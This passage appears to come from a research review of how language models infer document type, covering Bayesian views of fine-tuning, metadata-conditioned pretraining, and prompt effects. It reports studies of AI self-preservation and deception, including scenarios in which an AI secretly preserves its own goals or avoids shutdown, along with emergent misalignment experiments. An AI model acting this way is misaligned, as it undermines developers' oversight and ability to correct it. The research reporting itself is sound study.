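Real training also adds noise. In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) study rewards that are either 1 or 0, as when a program checks an answer. Suppose a model gives two correct solutions probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. An ideal update keeps their ratio at 3 to 1, just as conditioning on the answer being correct would. Actual updates rely on a limited number of sampled responses, which introduces errors, and these accumulate because each round starts from the result of the last. Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions,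 the model's responses become less varied on average even if they all get the same reward. Equal rewards contain no evidence, so true conditioning would leave the model unchanged.

### Fine-tuning as conditioning

The Bayesian form of the optimum suggests a broader view, that fine-tuning is conditioning. On this view, a tuned model behaves as the base model would if it had extra evidence about the document in front of it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) discusses a version for human feedback, the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis", and Marks and colleagues treat training examples as evidence about the Assistant's character. For a general document type or author z, the update would be

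p(z | examples) ∝ p(examples | z) × p(z)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". If each training dialogue is twice as likely to come from an expert as from a bluffer, ten independent dialogues favour the expert by 1,024 to 1. The model should then write like an expert on subjects that the dialogues never mentioned.

The derivation for reward training finds the best distribution separately for each training prompt, so training on coding requests doesn't determine the best response to a request for a recipe. The conditioning view goes beyond the derivation by claiming that the model shifts towards a kind of author or document and carries that shift over to other prompts.

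Plain supervised fine-tuning doesn't fit the formula either, because it has no reward and usually no KL penalty. Dierking and colleagues note that a fully flexible model would eventually assign probability 1 to the response in the training data, however improbable that response was at the start. Stopping training early can keep the tuned model close to its base. *Conditioning Predictive Models* cites evidence that adding an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training at the same distance from the base.

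Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Conditional Language Learning with Context*, provide some of the most direct evidence for part of this view. They note that the probability of a text x with a property c is p(x | c) × p(c), so training can raise it by making the property more expected, by improving predictions for texts that have it, or both. They continued training LLaMA-2, a base model, on 18 medical textbooks. Ordinary training made medical words much more probable after "The text is about" and words for other topics less probable. It also worsened predictions on general web text, mainly for the first few tokens. A shift in the prior would have this effect, since the prior matters most when the model has read little of the text.

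In a second version, they put the sentence "Following is an excerpt from a medical textbook." before each text and trained the model only on what followed. This hardly changed the topic probabilities, but beyond roughly the first hundred tokens of each text, predictions on the textbooks improved as much as with ordinary training. The model had learned medical content without coming to expect medicine everywhere, so changing the prior and learning content are at least partly separable.

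A random string of letters and digits worked as well as the sentence. Before training, the string made "CPU" more likely than "bone", and afterwards it made medical words more likely. The model had kept its general prior and learned a new cue for medical text. Reweighting existing document types accounts for the shift in topic during ordinary training, but not fully for the gain in medical content or the string's new meaning.

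### Tests of Bayesian consistency

If a model updates its beliefs correctly, text it generates should not change them on average, because that text contains no new information about the world. In the "What is the capital of France?" example, the question-and-answer page has a probability of 0.37. There is a 30% chance that "A:" comes next, which would raise this to 0.98, and a 70% chance that something else does, which would lower it to about 0.11, so the weighted average is still 0.37.

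Statisticians call this the martingale property. For coin flips, whose order is irrelevant, it also applies to forecasts, so a model should give heads the same probability on the next flip as on the 25th, averaged over the flips it generates in between. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3 and GPT-4 on biased coin flips, numbers drawn from a bell curve and made-up patient records.

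After 50 coin flips, most models passed the test on continuations of 25 flips, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures were more frequent on continuations of 100 flips. In the main bell-curve test, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on the patient records. Some models' uncertainty also shrank too slowly as they saw more data. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. The largest GPT-3 did better on coin flips than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which the researchers suggest may be due to instruction tuning.

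Small errors can build up over a long continuation. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it has a 63% chance of going wrong at least once in 100 steps. Falck and colleagues concentrate on short continuations for this reason.

Order can also matter to a Bayesian model of documents. A column of figures on the web may be a time series, and if the model gives this some probability, its forecasts should be able to drift. A model could therefore fail the test because it assigns probability to the wrong kinds of document, even if it updates on the evidence correctly. But 50 or 100 examples should usually be enough to rule out a strong trend, so this probably doesn't explain every failure.

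Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that order effects rule out exact Bayesian prediction and measure how far models fall short of it. They use bits, where predicting a fair coin flip takes one bit. After 256 binary examples, two Qwen2.5 models were only 0.020 and 0.011 bits per prediction worse than the Bayesian ideal. These figures include a small adjustment that kept the models from giving any option a probability near zero, and the models were mostly tuned versions. The results support approximate Bayesian prediction on simple lists, a much simpler task than inferring a document type.

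Other findings suggest that models update imperfectly rather than not at all. *Position* (2025) reports that networks designed for Bayesian prediction break the martingale property slightly in the first few steps and then settle. A failed martingale test therefore can't show by itself whether a model is approximating Bayesian inference poorly or using some other method. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, saw a similar pattern when a tuned Llama model answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly. Its probabilities drifted for about five answers and then stabilised, though the researchers note that stability alone doesn't prove consistency.

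Newer models still have this problem. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested models on a range of reasoning tasks and found that they generally violate Bayes' rule when updating beliefs in context. However, Laubrock's work on AI-written German shows that a model's explicit judgements can be worse than the information in its internal states. So a model could revise a scientific hypothesis badly and still use "A:" correctly when continuing a page.

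### Learned association as a rival account

A model might predict "Paris" after "A:" because city names followed similar text in its training data, without any internal variable for the kind of page. Kernel regression, a mathematical version of this idea, predicts by averaging the outcomes of known examples, with more weight on those that resemble the current case. *Understanding Emergent In-Context Learning from a Kernel Regression Perspective* (2023) applies it to the hidden Markov setting that Xie and colleagues used. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) proves that adapting to context is equivalent to a form of kernel regression in a simplified setting with fixed features and linear outputs.

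The two accounts overlap considerably. Both produce a weighted average of predictions, and a similarity score could supply the weights in place of a posterior. Chlon and colleagues found evidence against the simplest alternative, a predictor that only counts earlier outcomes. After a single example, such a predictor gives every unseen symbol a probability of zero. The Qwen models gave some probability to unseen symbols, and their predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones. The counting and Bayesian predictions converge as examples accumulate, so the comparison is informative mainly when there are few examples.

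In a harder test, researchers could teach a model that an unfamiliar symbol precedes lists of ingredients, then check whether the symbol also makes "Preheat the oven" more probable, even though the two never appeared together in training. A shared representation of recipes would have this effect, but separate associations between the symbol and particular ingredients would not. A similarity measure that already grouped recipe texts together would also have this effect, but the difference between that account and a shared representation is largely one of description.

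### Changes that no reweighting describes

In one sense, any tuned model is a reweighting of its base model. If both models give every text a nonzero probability, one can define a "reward" as the logarithm of the tuned model's probability divided by the base model's, and the formula for reward training will fit exactly. The reweighting claim is testable only in a narrower form, which is that training changes the weights on document types or characters, p(z), but not the predictions for each of them, p(next | prefix, z). The textbook experiment is evidence against this narrower claim as a complete account.

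Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, found further evidence against the view that fine-tuning merely changes which character a model adopts by default. They studied emergent misalignment, which is harmful behaviour on unrelated prompts after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code. They asked models to answer a moral questionnaire in the role of 100 different characters. If the view were right, naming a character in the prompt should largely restore that character's usual answers.

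Training on insecure code raised the share of GPT-4o's answers that used one of the two most extreme ratings from 19% to 73%. Its answers in the same role also became less repeatable, and in another model the internal states for different characters became less varied. Costa and Vicente conclude that the model's ability to represent distinct characters had deteriorated. But training on secure code also raised GPT-4o's share of extreme answers, to 48%, so some of the change was probably an effect of fine-tuning in general. Another possible explanation is that training shifted the model so strongly towards one reckless character that the shift persisted even when the model was told to play another, though the less varied internal states make this less likely to be the whole explanation.

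Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, contrasts two explanations of why the effects of narrow training spread to other behaviour. On the "inference" account, the model treats bad code as evidence about its author and revises its picture of that author in every context. On the "accumulation" account, training alters directions in the network that happen to affect other behaviour too. In one tuned Qwen model, Nadaf found a set of internal directions that distinguished reckless from careful speakers before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking these directions during training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but also removed the narrow behaviour the training was meant to teach.

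The first training update on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more strongly than an update on the same code with a prompt that presented it as educational. This fits the inference account, since only the implied intention differed. But an update on ordinary chat pushed the model more strongly than either. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that fine-tuning reuses existing structure than that it works by inferring an author.

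The form of the training text also matters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found that human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, while instructions and responses derived from the same content did. A defender of the conditioning view can reasonably reply that a web page is evidence about web pages, while a response in a dialogue is evidence about the Assistant. But the view could also accommodate the opposite result unless it specifies in advance what each kind of training text is evidence about.

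## Pretraining experiments: labelling, sorting and rewriting the training documents

To find out how a model benefits from information about a document's kind, researchers have labelled the training documents and compared the resulting model with an ordinary base model. They have also trained models on text in a single register and changed how the training text describes AI systems. Pretraining is expensive, so most of these experiments use small models and one training run per condition.

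### CTRL and its source labels

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) at Salesforce trained CTRL, a 1.63-billion-parameter model, on 140 GB of text. Every training sequence began with a control code, a word that named its source, such as Wikipedia, old books, Amazon reviews or one of 45 Reddit forums. The code supplied the document type z in the mixture formula, so the model only had to learn how texts of each type continue.

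The same opening led to very different texts depending on the code. After the code for horror stories, "A knife" began a scene with a weeping spider. After the code for reviews, the text read "A knife is a tool and this one does the job well", followed by a rating of 4.0.

For many web pages, the label included the page's address, so the researchers could prompt CTRL with addresses they had invented. A CNN address ending in "us-president-meets-british-pm" produced a story about Bush and Blair when dated 2007, Obama and Cameron when dated 2014, and Trump and May when dated 2018. The model had learned to use a document's date as well as its source, but only roughly, since Blair had left office three months before the 2007 date. The site also changed the meaning of "star-spotted" in an address. A CNN address produced an astronomy story, while one from an entertainment site produced a story about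 a sighting of the actress Winona Ryder.

Keskar and colleagues also used the model to guess where a text came from. They calculated how probable the text was under each code and applied Bayes' rule, with equal priors because the real proportions favoured the largest sources too heavily. The most likely source for "My landlord is suing me for unpaid rent." was a legal advice forum, and for the opening of a Shakespeare sonnet it was Project Gutenberg, a library of old books. But small changes could alter the ranking. Adding a full stop to "Global warming is a lie" changed the most likely source from a forum for simple explanations to a forum for unpopular opinions.

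These are individual examples, and Keskar and colleagues didn't measure how often a code had the intended effect. They also did the reverse calculation outside the network. It shows that the model's probabilities contain information about a text's source, but not that the model infers the source when the code is missing.

### MeCo: labels for most of training

CTRL is designed to be used with a code every time. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) introduces MeCo, a method meant to give a model the benefits of labels while letting it also work without them. For the first 90% of training, each document comes after a line with its site's address, such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org". The last 10% uses plain documents. The model learns to predict only the text of the documents, not the addresses.

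A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens scored 56.7% on average across ten tests of knowledge and common sense. An ordinary model scored 55.7% after the same amount of training and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so MeCo reached the same score with 33% less data. With MeCo, accuracy rose from 46.0% to 51.2% on a science test but fell from 54.2% to 52.6% on one about social situations. MeCo also didn't make the model better at predicting plain text overall. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 13.3, compared with 13.2 for the ordinary model trained on 160 billion tokens and 12.9 for the one trained on 240 billion.

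The model needs some training without labels. When Gao and colleagues skipped the final unlabelled stage and kept the addresses throughout training, the model's average score when tested without them fell to 50.3%, well below the ordinary model's. Mixing in 10% plain documents from the start gave 56.4%, so a small amount of unlabelled training prevents most of the harm.

Even after the final stage, the model still responded to addresses. Gao and colleagues made up a suitable one for each test, such as www.factquizmaster.com, and put it before the questions. This raised MeCo's average from 56.7% to 57.2%, but the ordinary model's only from 55.7% to 55.8%. Real addresses had larger effects when the prompt contained no worked examples:

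| Address before the question | Common-sense questions | Easy science questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 69.6% |
| boards.4chan.org (a forum known for offensive posts) | 53.6% | 66.7% |
| www.factmonster.com (a trivia site) | 60.9% | 70.7% |

On the common-sense questions, most of the 7.3-point gap between the two sites comes from the gain with the trivia site's address. That address suggests both a reliable source and a page of questions and answers, and the experiment can't separate these effects. Models also learn some of these associations from ordinary pretraining. Starting with Wikipedia's address made random output less toxic in both models, though the effect was larger with MeCo.

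### Why labels might help

Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string, which still identified documents from the same site but no longer described the site. The average stayed at 56.7%. This suggests that labels help by grouping documents, even when the labels themselves are meaningless. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with medical textbooks supports this, since a random string worked as well as a descriptive sentence. But an invented address presumably wouldn't steer a model trained on random strings, because a new string wouldn't match any group of documents from training.

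The groups can also be topics. Short topic labels written by a language model, such as "Technology leader biography", gave 56.6%. Keeping only the end of the web address, such as "org", gave 56.2%, so very broad groups seem to help less. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn which sources are most useful and give them more weight, or that the labels may help it organise what it learns. Their experiments don't show which explanation is right.

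Labels may also help a model ignore unrelated text. When Gao and colleagues let models see earlier documents in the same training sequence, the ordinary model's average score dropped by 0.7 points and MeCo's dropped by 0.1. Special tokens already marked where each document began and ended, so any benefit from the labels probably came from the information they gave about the new document.

These differences are small, and each comes from a single run. To estimate the random variation, Gao and colleagues repeated the last 10% of the ordinary model's training with different data, and the average varied by about 0.1 points. This estimate leaves out variation from the first 90% of training. MeCo did better at four model sizes, up to 8 billion parameters, and with three web collections. That consistency is more reassuring, although the gain for the smallest model was only 0.2 points.

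### Which labels help

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) couldn't reproduce MeCo's gain in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. With five worked examples in each prompt, their version of MeCo averaged 46.7% on nine tests, the same as their ordinary model. They suggest that differences in data, model or testing software may explain the result.

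Labelling documents with their full address did help, with 10% unlabelled text mixed in throughout. This model matched the ordinary one after only 60 billion tokens and finished at 47.8%. But the advantage nearly disappeared when the prompts had no worked examples (46.9% against 46.7%). Neither quality scores nor Wettig and colleagues' topic and format labels helped.

Although the topic and format labels did not make training more efficient, they could still steer what the model wrote. The researchers amplified a label's effect by comparing the model's scores for the next token with and without the label and multiplying the difference by four. Under an amplified label for a personal blog about fashion, the model continued "Julius Caesar was assassinated because" with "he wore too much jewelry". With the label at its normal strength, the model gave a political motive and then turned to Roman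 clothing.

*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) found that the earlier quality and topic labels were too coarse. The quality scores had only three levels, because the researchers had rounded them to whole numbers and the dataset excluded low-scoring pages. Scores in steps of a tenth raised the average from 46.6% to 47.3%. Replacing the fixed topic and format categories with labels that a language model wrote freely raised it from 46.7% to 47.3%. This fits the results for random strings, which still separated thousands of websites.

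Some of the gain may be unrelated to the kind of document, because adding five new tokens that carried no information about the document raised the average to 47.1%. The researchers averaged three runs for each method that beat the ordinary model, but apparently not for the ordinary model, so differences of a few tenths of a point are hard to interpret.

### When labels weaken inference

Labels can also make a model worse at inferring a document's kind. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) showed this in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* using an artificial language, so they knew exactly how each text was generated. A text starts as one symbol, and five rounds of rules expand every symbol into two or three others. Each round uses one of two sets of rules, giving 32 possible grammars. The labels identified which set was used in the first round,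 the first three, or all five. Half of the training texts had blanks instead of labels.

The researchers then gave each model the start of a text without a label and checked whether its completion was grammatical:

| Rounds labelled in training | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
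| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

With a five-token prompt, the models trained on detailed labels almost always failed. Probes of their internal states identified the grammar no better than chance, while probes of the model trained without labels did much better. With prompts of 50 or 100 tokens, most of the difference disappeared.

The mixture formula helps to explain this. To continue an unlabelled text, a model has to work out both which grammar applies and how texts in that grammar continue. A label gives the grammar, so a model trained with labels gets less practice at identifying it. The model should therefore become better at continuing a text in a known grammar and worse at identifying the grammar. With a long prompt, the grammar is easy to identify, so the benefit remains.

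The same explanation could account for why web addresses helped Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi's model only when the prompt included worked examples, and why MeCo needs a final stage of training without labels. However, half of the training texts for Higuchi and colleagues' models had no labels, and the models still failed on short prompts, so training on unlabelled text doesn't always prevent the problem.

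Other results from the same experiment make the size of the effect uncertain. All the models predicted the next token about equally well when tested without labels, even near the start of a text. Higuchi and colleagues attribute this to the two effects offsetting each other, but the effects would have to cancel almost exactly at every position. The shortest prompts in such a small language probably also lead to only a few distinct completions, so one mistake could affect the whole score.

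Placing the label after the document should avoid the problem, because the model then has to predict the label from the text. Fan and colleagues tried this in *Beyond URLs* with the detailed topic and format labels. Their model needed 80 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion, a smaller reduction than with addresses at the start. Learning to recognise a document's kind therefore seems useful in itself, though the model may also learn from the extra text in the labels.

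The same researchers found that probes could identify a web page's topic slightly better in models trained with labels at the start, which seems to contradict the grammar study. But they measured this up to 100 tokens into a page, and in the artificial language most of the disadvantage had disappeared by then. None of these studies tested whether labels make it harder to recognise a real web page from its first few words.

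### Training on one register at a time

Myntti and colleagues varied which documents a model learned from, instead of adding labels to them. They used an automatic classifier to sort web pages by register and trained a separate 1.71-billion-parameter model on each of the nine main registers. They also trained models on two subregisters (news, and descriptions of things or people) and on hybrid pages that combine instructions with information. They trained each model on up to 100 billion tokens, then evaluated it on nine multiple-choice tests without giving it worked examples.

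The hybrid pages produced the best of these models, and the only one to beat a model trained on the full mix of web text. Descriptions, how-to pages and opinion came next. Lyrics, machine-translated text and promotional pages did worst, and news also did poorly. The researchers had not expected news to do so badly or opinion to do so well.

The average hides large differences between tests. The how-to model was among the best at reasoning about physical objects and at choosing how a passage should end, but among the worst on academic subjects. The model trained on narrative did well on questions about social situations but scored barely above chance on hard science questions. The model trained on informational description had the opposite strengths, with the best results on science and academic subjects.

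A model trained on one register never has to tell registers apart, so this experiment measures what models learn from each register. But it also suggests why recognising the register could matter in an ordinary base model. If the model ties practical knowledge to the style of how-to pages, it may use that knowledge less when a prompt looks like a news report. Testing this would require giving one model the same question in different registers.

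Models trained on mixtures of registers scored higher than those trained on any single register. The best mixture combined the hybrid pages, how-to pages, descriptions and opinion in equal parts, and the model trained on it beat one trained on FineWeb, a widely used collection of filtered web text. Adding narrative made little difference, but adding discussion forums and then spoken text clearly lowered the scores. Every mixture had the same total of 100 billion tokens, so adding a register meant using less text from the others. Forum text may therefore be harmless in itself but less useful for these tests than the text it replaced.

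None of the tests measures the ability to write a poem or follow a conversation, so the models trained on lyrics and forums had little chance to do well. Training the lyrics model also required repeating its text about five times, although the model was already doing badly before the repeats began. Because only one model was trained on each dataset, the large gaps between registers are more reliable than the exact order of those in the middle.

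### Changing how pretraining text describes AI

The experiments described so far measure base models. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether pretraining on descriptions of misbehaving AI systems leads a model to misbehave when it plays an AI assistant. They measured the effect both before and after post-training.

The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens. One model used ordinary web text. For another, they removed most text about AI, including text about fictional villains such as HAL 9000. For others, they kept the web text and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions. In one version the AI behaves well, and in the other it seeks power, deceives people or avoids being shut down. The synthetic documents included research papers, news articles and film plots.

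The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly preserve its own. For the base models, each prompt began by telling the model that it was an AI. The researchers had written the synthetic documents around 2,671 of the scenarios and held back the rest to see whether the effect carried over. They then gave the main models the same fine-tuning and DPO, and tested them again as "a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant". The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action:

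| Pretraining text about AI | Base model | Base model, held-out scenarios | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misbehaving AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Misbehaving AI added at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Well-behaved AI added at the end | 1% | 1% | 9% |

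The well-behaved examples had the clearest effect, which also appeared in the held-out scenarios and lasted through post-training. The words "You are an AI" seem to work like one of CTRL's codes. They indicate what kind of character comes next, and the pretraining documents determine how that character behaves. This supports the view that post-training starts from a character the base model already has. But the synthetic documents closely resembled the test scenarios, so the models may have learned how to answer such questions without learning a broader character. Their scores on general personality tests changed little.

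The evidence that ordinary web text makes models misbehave is weaker. The ordinary base model scored 45%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. It also had the strongest tendency to choose an answer by its position. The researchers tested both answer orders, which pulls such a model's score towards 50%, so some of the improvement after removing text about AI may come from a weaker position bias. Adding examples of misbehaviour at the end gave a score of 74%, which is well above chance and is better evidence that descriptions of bad behaviour can make models misbehave.

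The examples added at the end changed the base models more than those included throughout pretraining, even though they made up only about 500 million tokens, roughly a tenth as many. After post-training, the well-behaved examples worked equally well either way, but the timing of the misbehaving examples still mattered. When the misbehaving examples appeared throughout pretraining, the final model chose harmful actions less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to train away, but they have no clear explanation. Each training run took about 20,000 GPU hours, so they trained each version only once, and the result could be due to chance variation between runs.

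They also tried stories about good AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. These worked much less well than the main set of synthetic documents. This may be because a model treats fiction as poor evidence about real AI systems, but it could also be because much of the text was plot and the stories rarely involved the kinds of decision in the test. A fairer comparison would present the same decisions once as news and once as fiction.

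The well-behaved examples lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability from 49% to between 45% and 47%. The post-training was fairly limited, with no reinforcement learning and safety examples that mostly concerned harmful requests from users, not deception or power-seeking by the AI. Post-training aimed directly at those behaviours might have removed more of the difference between the models.

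## Prompting experiments: the same model in different apparent documents

A prompting experiment gives one model the same request with different text around it. The weights stay the same, so any consistent difference in the output comes from the surrounding text. Unlike in the labelling experiments, researchers don't have to train a new model for each condition, so they can compare hundreds of prefixes and include very large models.

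### Sample conversations and buggy code

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) ran an early experiment of this kind in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They placed fourteen sample conversations, the ones Marks and colleagues recall, before requests to Anthropic's base models, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters. The conversations totalled about 4,600 words, and none showed the assistant turning down a dangerous request or resisting manipulation. The models often avoided harmful behaviour anyway, so they had apparently inferred more about the assistant's character than the examples showed. A later prompt called URIAL gets assistant-like answers from base models with only three examples and brief instructions.

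Askell and colleagues also trained the effect into the weights by adjusting a model until its predictions without the conversations in the prompt matched its earlier predictions with them. This worked better than fine-tuning on the text of the conversations, perhaps because the predictions reflect everything the model inferred from the conversations, including things that none of them shows.

With the conversations in the prompt, small models did worse on language and coding tests, though large models did about as well as before. A model that imitates an honest assistant may also make false claims about itself, such as implying that it can book a flight.

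Text before a request can also lower the quality of what the model writes next. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) found that Codex, an OpenAI model trained further on public code, wrote worse code when the prompt contained subtle bugs. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) notes that the gap in code quality between buggy and clean prompts grew with model size, even though larger models wrote more correct code overall. The bugs may serve as evidence about the programmer. In the training data, buggy code is probably followed by more buggy code, so a better predictor should write more bugs after seeing some.

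*Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), a later study, suggests a different explanation for some failures of this kind. Four models completed half-written programs. They succeeded 41% to 55% of the time with the original code, but at most 3.1% of the time when it contained a potential bug. They did better with no code at all (4% to 9%). The researchers suspect that the models overlooked the small changes. If a plus sign near the start of a function has become a minus sign, the usual ending is wrong, but a model that misses the change will still write it. This explanation doesn't apply when the bugs are in a separate, finished function, because the usual ending of the new function is still correct.

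### Chat templates on base models

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested how base models respond to chat templates. They gave each model 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response answered the question or just continued the text. When the prompt was only the question, the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often of the models tested. Both it and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered more often with the R1 template, which introduces a conversation between a user and an assistant who thinks before answering.

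The Qwen2.5 base models from the Chinese company Alibaba showed the opposite pattern, answering every question when there was no template. Templates also lowered the scores of the two mathematical versions, averaged over five sets of problems:

| Text around the question | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1% | 38.2% |
| Qwen's own chat template | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| Four worked examples | 19.7% | 23.8% |
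| R1 template | 7.9% | 0.0% |

Liu and colleagues point out that Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining data included questions and answers from a chat model. They suspect that each answer followed its question with no chat markers in between. If so, a bare question would resemble the start of a solved problem in that data, while a chat template would be unfamiliar. They inferred this from the scores, so it remains a hypothesis.

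The hypothesis doesn't easily explain the whole table. Worked examples also place answers directly after questions, yet they lowered the larger model's average by 14 points. Perhaps the example solutions were shorter than those the model would have written by itself, or in a different style. The 0.0% score is also surprising for a model that solved 69% of one problem set with no template. Part of the drop may have come from answers that the scoring program couldn't read, as happened when Olmo 3's base model produced template markers.

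The R1 template also brought out a style of reasoning that some researchers had credited to reinforcement learning. Before any such training, DeepSeek-V3-Base sometimes wrote "Aha!" or "wait" and rechecked its work. These passages were more common in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained with reinforcement learning, but they didn't necessarily make its answers more accurate.

A template can help even when its wording is irrelevant to the task. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, asked models whether one sentence followed from another. Some templates described this task, others described a different one, such as identifying sports news, and others inserted an unrelated sentence about boiling bonito flakes. With 16 solved examples in the prompt, the base model GPT-3 did about equally well with all of these templates, but much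 worse when the two sentences appeared with no added text. The solved examples may have made the task so clear that the instructions added little, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a prompt works because of its meaning.

### "Okay" and other openings

The first words of a response can matter as much as the prompt. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) noticed this in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* when they gave the base model Olmo-3-7B the 500 competition problems in MATH-500, using a prompt whose last sentence had no full stop. Most responses began by adding the full stop, then continued either on the next line or after a blank line. Those with a blank line were correct 71.6% of the time, compared with 24.8% for those without. Responses with a blank line also did much better than other responses to the same problem, so the difference wasn't just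 due to easier problems.

To test whether the opening itself made the difference, the researchers used prefilling. The probability of a response can be split into two factors:

p(opening, rest | problem) = p(opening | problem) × p(rest | problem, opening)

Prefilling fixes the opening, so it isolates the second factor. The researchers looked for useful openings without using the correct answers. They listed 20 openings of one or two tokens that the model was likely to write by itself. For each opening, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 30 training problems, and the researchers chose the opening that led to the most consistent answers. Consistent answers can still be wrong, but when the researchers later tested 500 openings on MATH-500, the chosen one was within 1.1 points of the best.

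The chosen opening for Olmo-3-7B was a full stop and a blank line, which form a single token, followed by "Okay". The table compares it with a version of the model trained by reinforcement learning, without any fine-tuning on examples first:

| Problems | Base model | Base model with "Okay" opening | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42.2% | 77.9% | 75.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 45.1% | 85.9% | 60.5% |
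| AMC 23 (competition) | 30.9% | 59.5% | 66.2% |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition) | 12.0% | 23.3% | 35.2% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 50.2% | 69.8% | 68.5% |

The opening matched or beat reinforcement learning on three of the five sets, but not on the two harder competitions. For Qwen3-14B, a newer base model from Alibaba, the chosen opening was "Alright,". It raised the MATH-500 score from 72.2% to 86.6%, close to the 86.8% reached after reinforcement learning, but slightly lowered the programming score.

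The opening mainly made correct answers more frequent on problems the model could already solve. With 16 attempts at each MATH-500 problem, Olmo-3-7B solved 94.0% of them at least once without the opening and 95.4% with it. In one problem, 834 students make up two-thirds of a school, and the task is to find the total enrollment. The model gave 1002 and stopped when its response began with "Answer", but worked through the problem and correctly gave 1251 when it began with "Okay".

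Longer responses don't fully explain the improvement. Ten random openings also lengthened responses but scored only 27% to 47%. When Wang and colleagues cut all responses off at the same length, "Okay" still had an advantage at every limit from 1,000 tokens up. The opening also worked better than an explicit instruction. GEPA, a program with access to the correct answers, came up with the opening "Let's analyze the problem carefully.", which scored 67.0%.

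Either part of Olmo's opening worked almost as well alone. With just the full stop and blank line, the model scored 76.6%, probably because it nearly always wrote "Okay" next. With "Okay" directly after the prompt, it scored 74.9%, though it almost never began that way on its own. With a full stop and only a single line break, it scored 26.2% and often continued with "Answer" or "Problem", as if the document were a worksheet.

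The opening still mattered when the prompt included examples. After four short worked solutions, Olmo-3-7B scored 38.8%, and adding the "Okay" opening raised this to 67.5%. Openings also changed how often the model refused requests, and the effect of "Okay" on refusals depended on the spacing and punctuation before it.

### What reinforcement learning changed

Wang and colleagues then trained Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-14B themselves, rewarding correct answers to MATH problems. Olmo's probability of beginning with the "Okay" opening rose from 0.14 to 0.65, and Qwen's probability of beginning with "Alright," rose from 0.04 to 0.58. The researchers also compared each model's next-token probabilities before and after training, given the same preceding text. The probabilities differed most in the first two tokens of the response and were largely similar after that.

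In a more direct test, one version of Olmo wrote the opening and the other continued from there:

| Opening by | Rest by | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 41.7% |
| Base model | Trained model | 43.7% |
| Trained model | Trained model | 75.1% |
| Trained model | Base model | 77.7% |

The score depended almost entirely on which model wrote the opening. These openings were sometimes longer than two tokens, since they ran until two tokens past the first blank line. But editing a single weight matrix in the base model so that it would usually begin with "Okay" gave nearly the same accuracy as prefilling, without any reinforcement learning.

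These results fit the narrow reweighting claim well. Training mostly changed how likely the model was to begin a certain kind of response and had little effect on how it continued. The results also agree with *Echo Chamber* (2025), which found that reinforcement learning amplifies patterns from pretraining.

Training taught Wang and colleagues' Olmo-3-32B model to begin its answers in the right way after the training prompt, but this carried over only partly to another prompt. With the training prompt, the model scored 89.7% on MATH-500, and adding the "Okay" opening made no difference. With the other prompt, it scored 54.3% without the opening and 92.4% with it.

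The researchers caution that their results apply to reinforcement learning on a base model. Post-training in several stages may add abilities that no opening can bring out. In the first table, the trained Olmo model scored 12 points higher on AIME 2024 than the base model with the "Okay" opening, which suggests that reinforcement learning also adds something on the hardest problems.

### Making "chicken" a cue for reasoning

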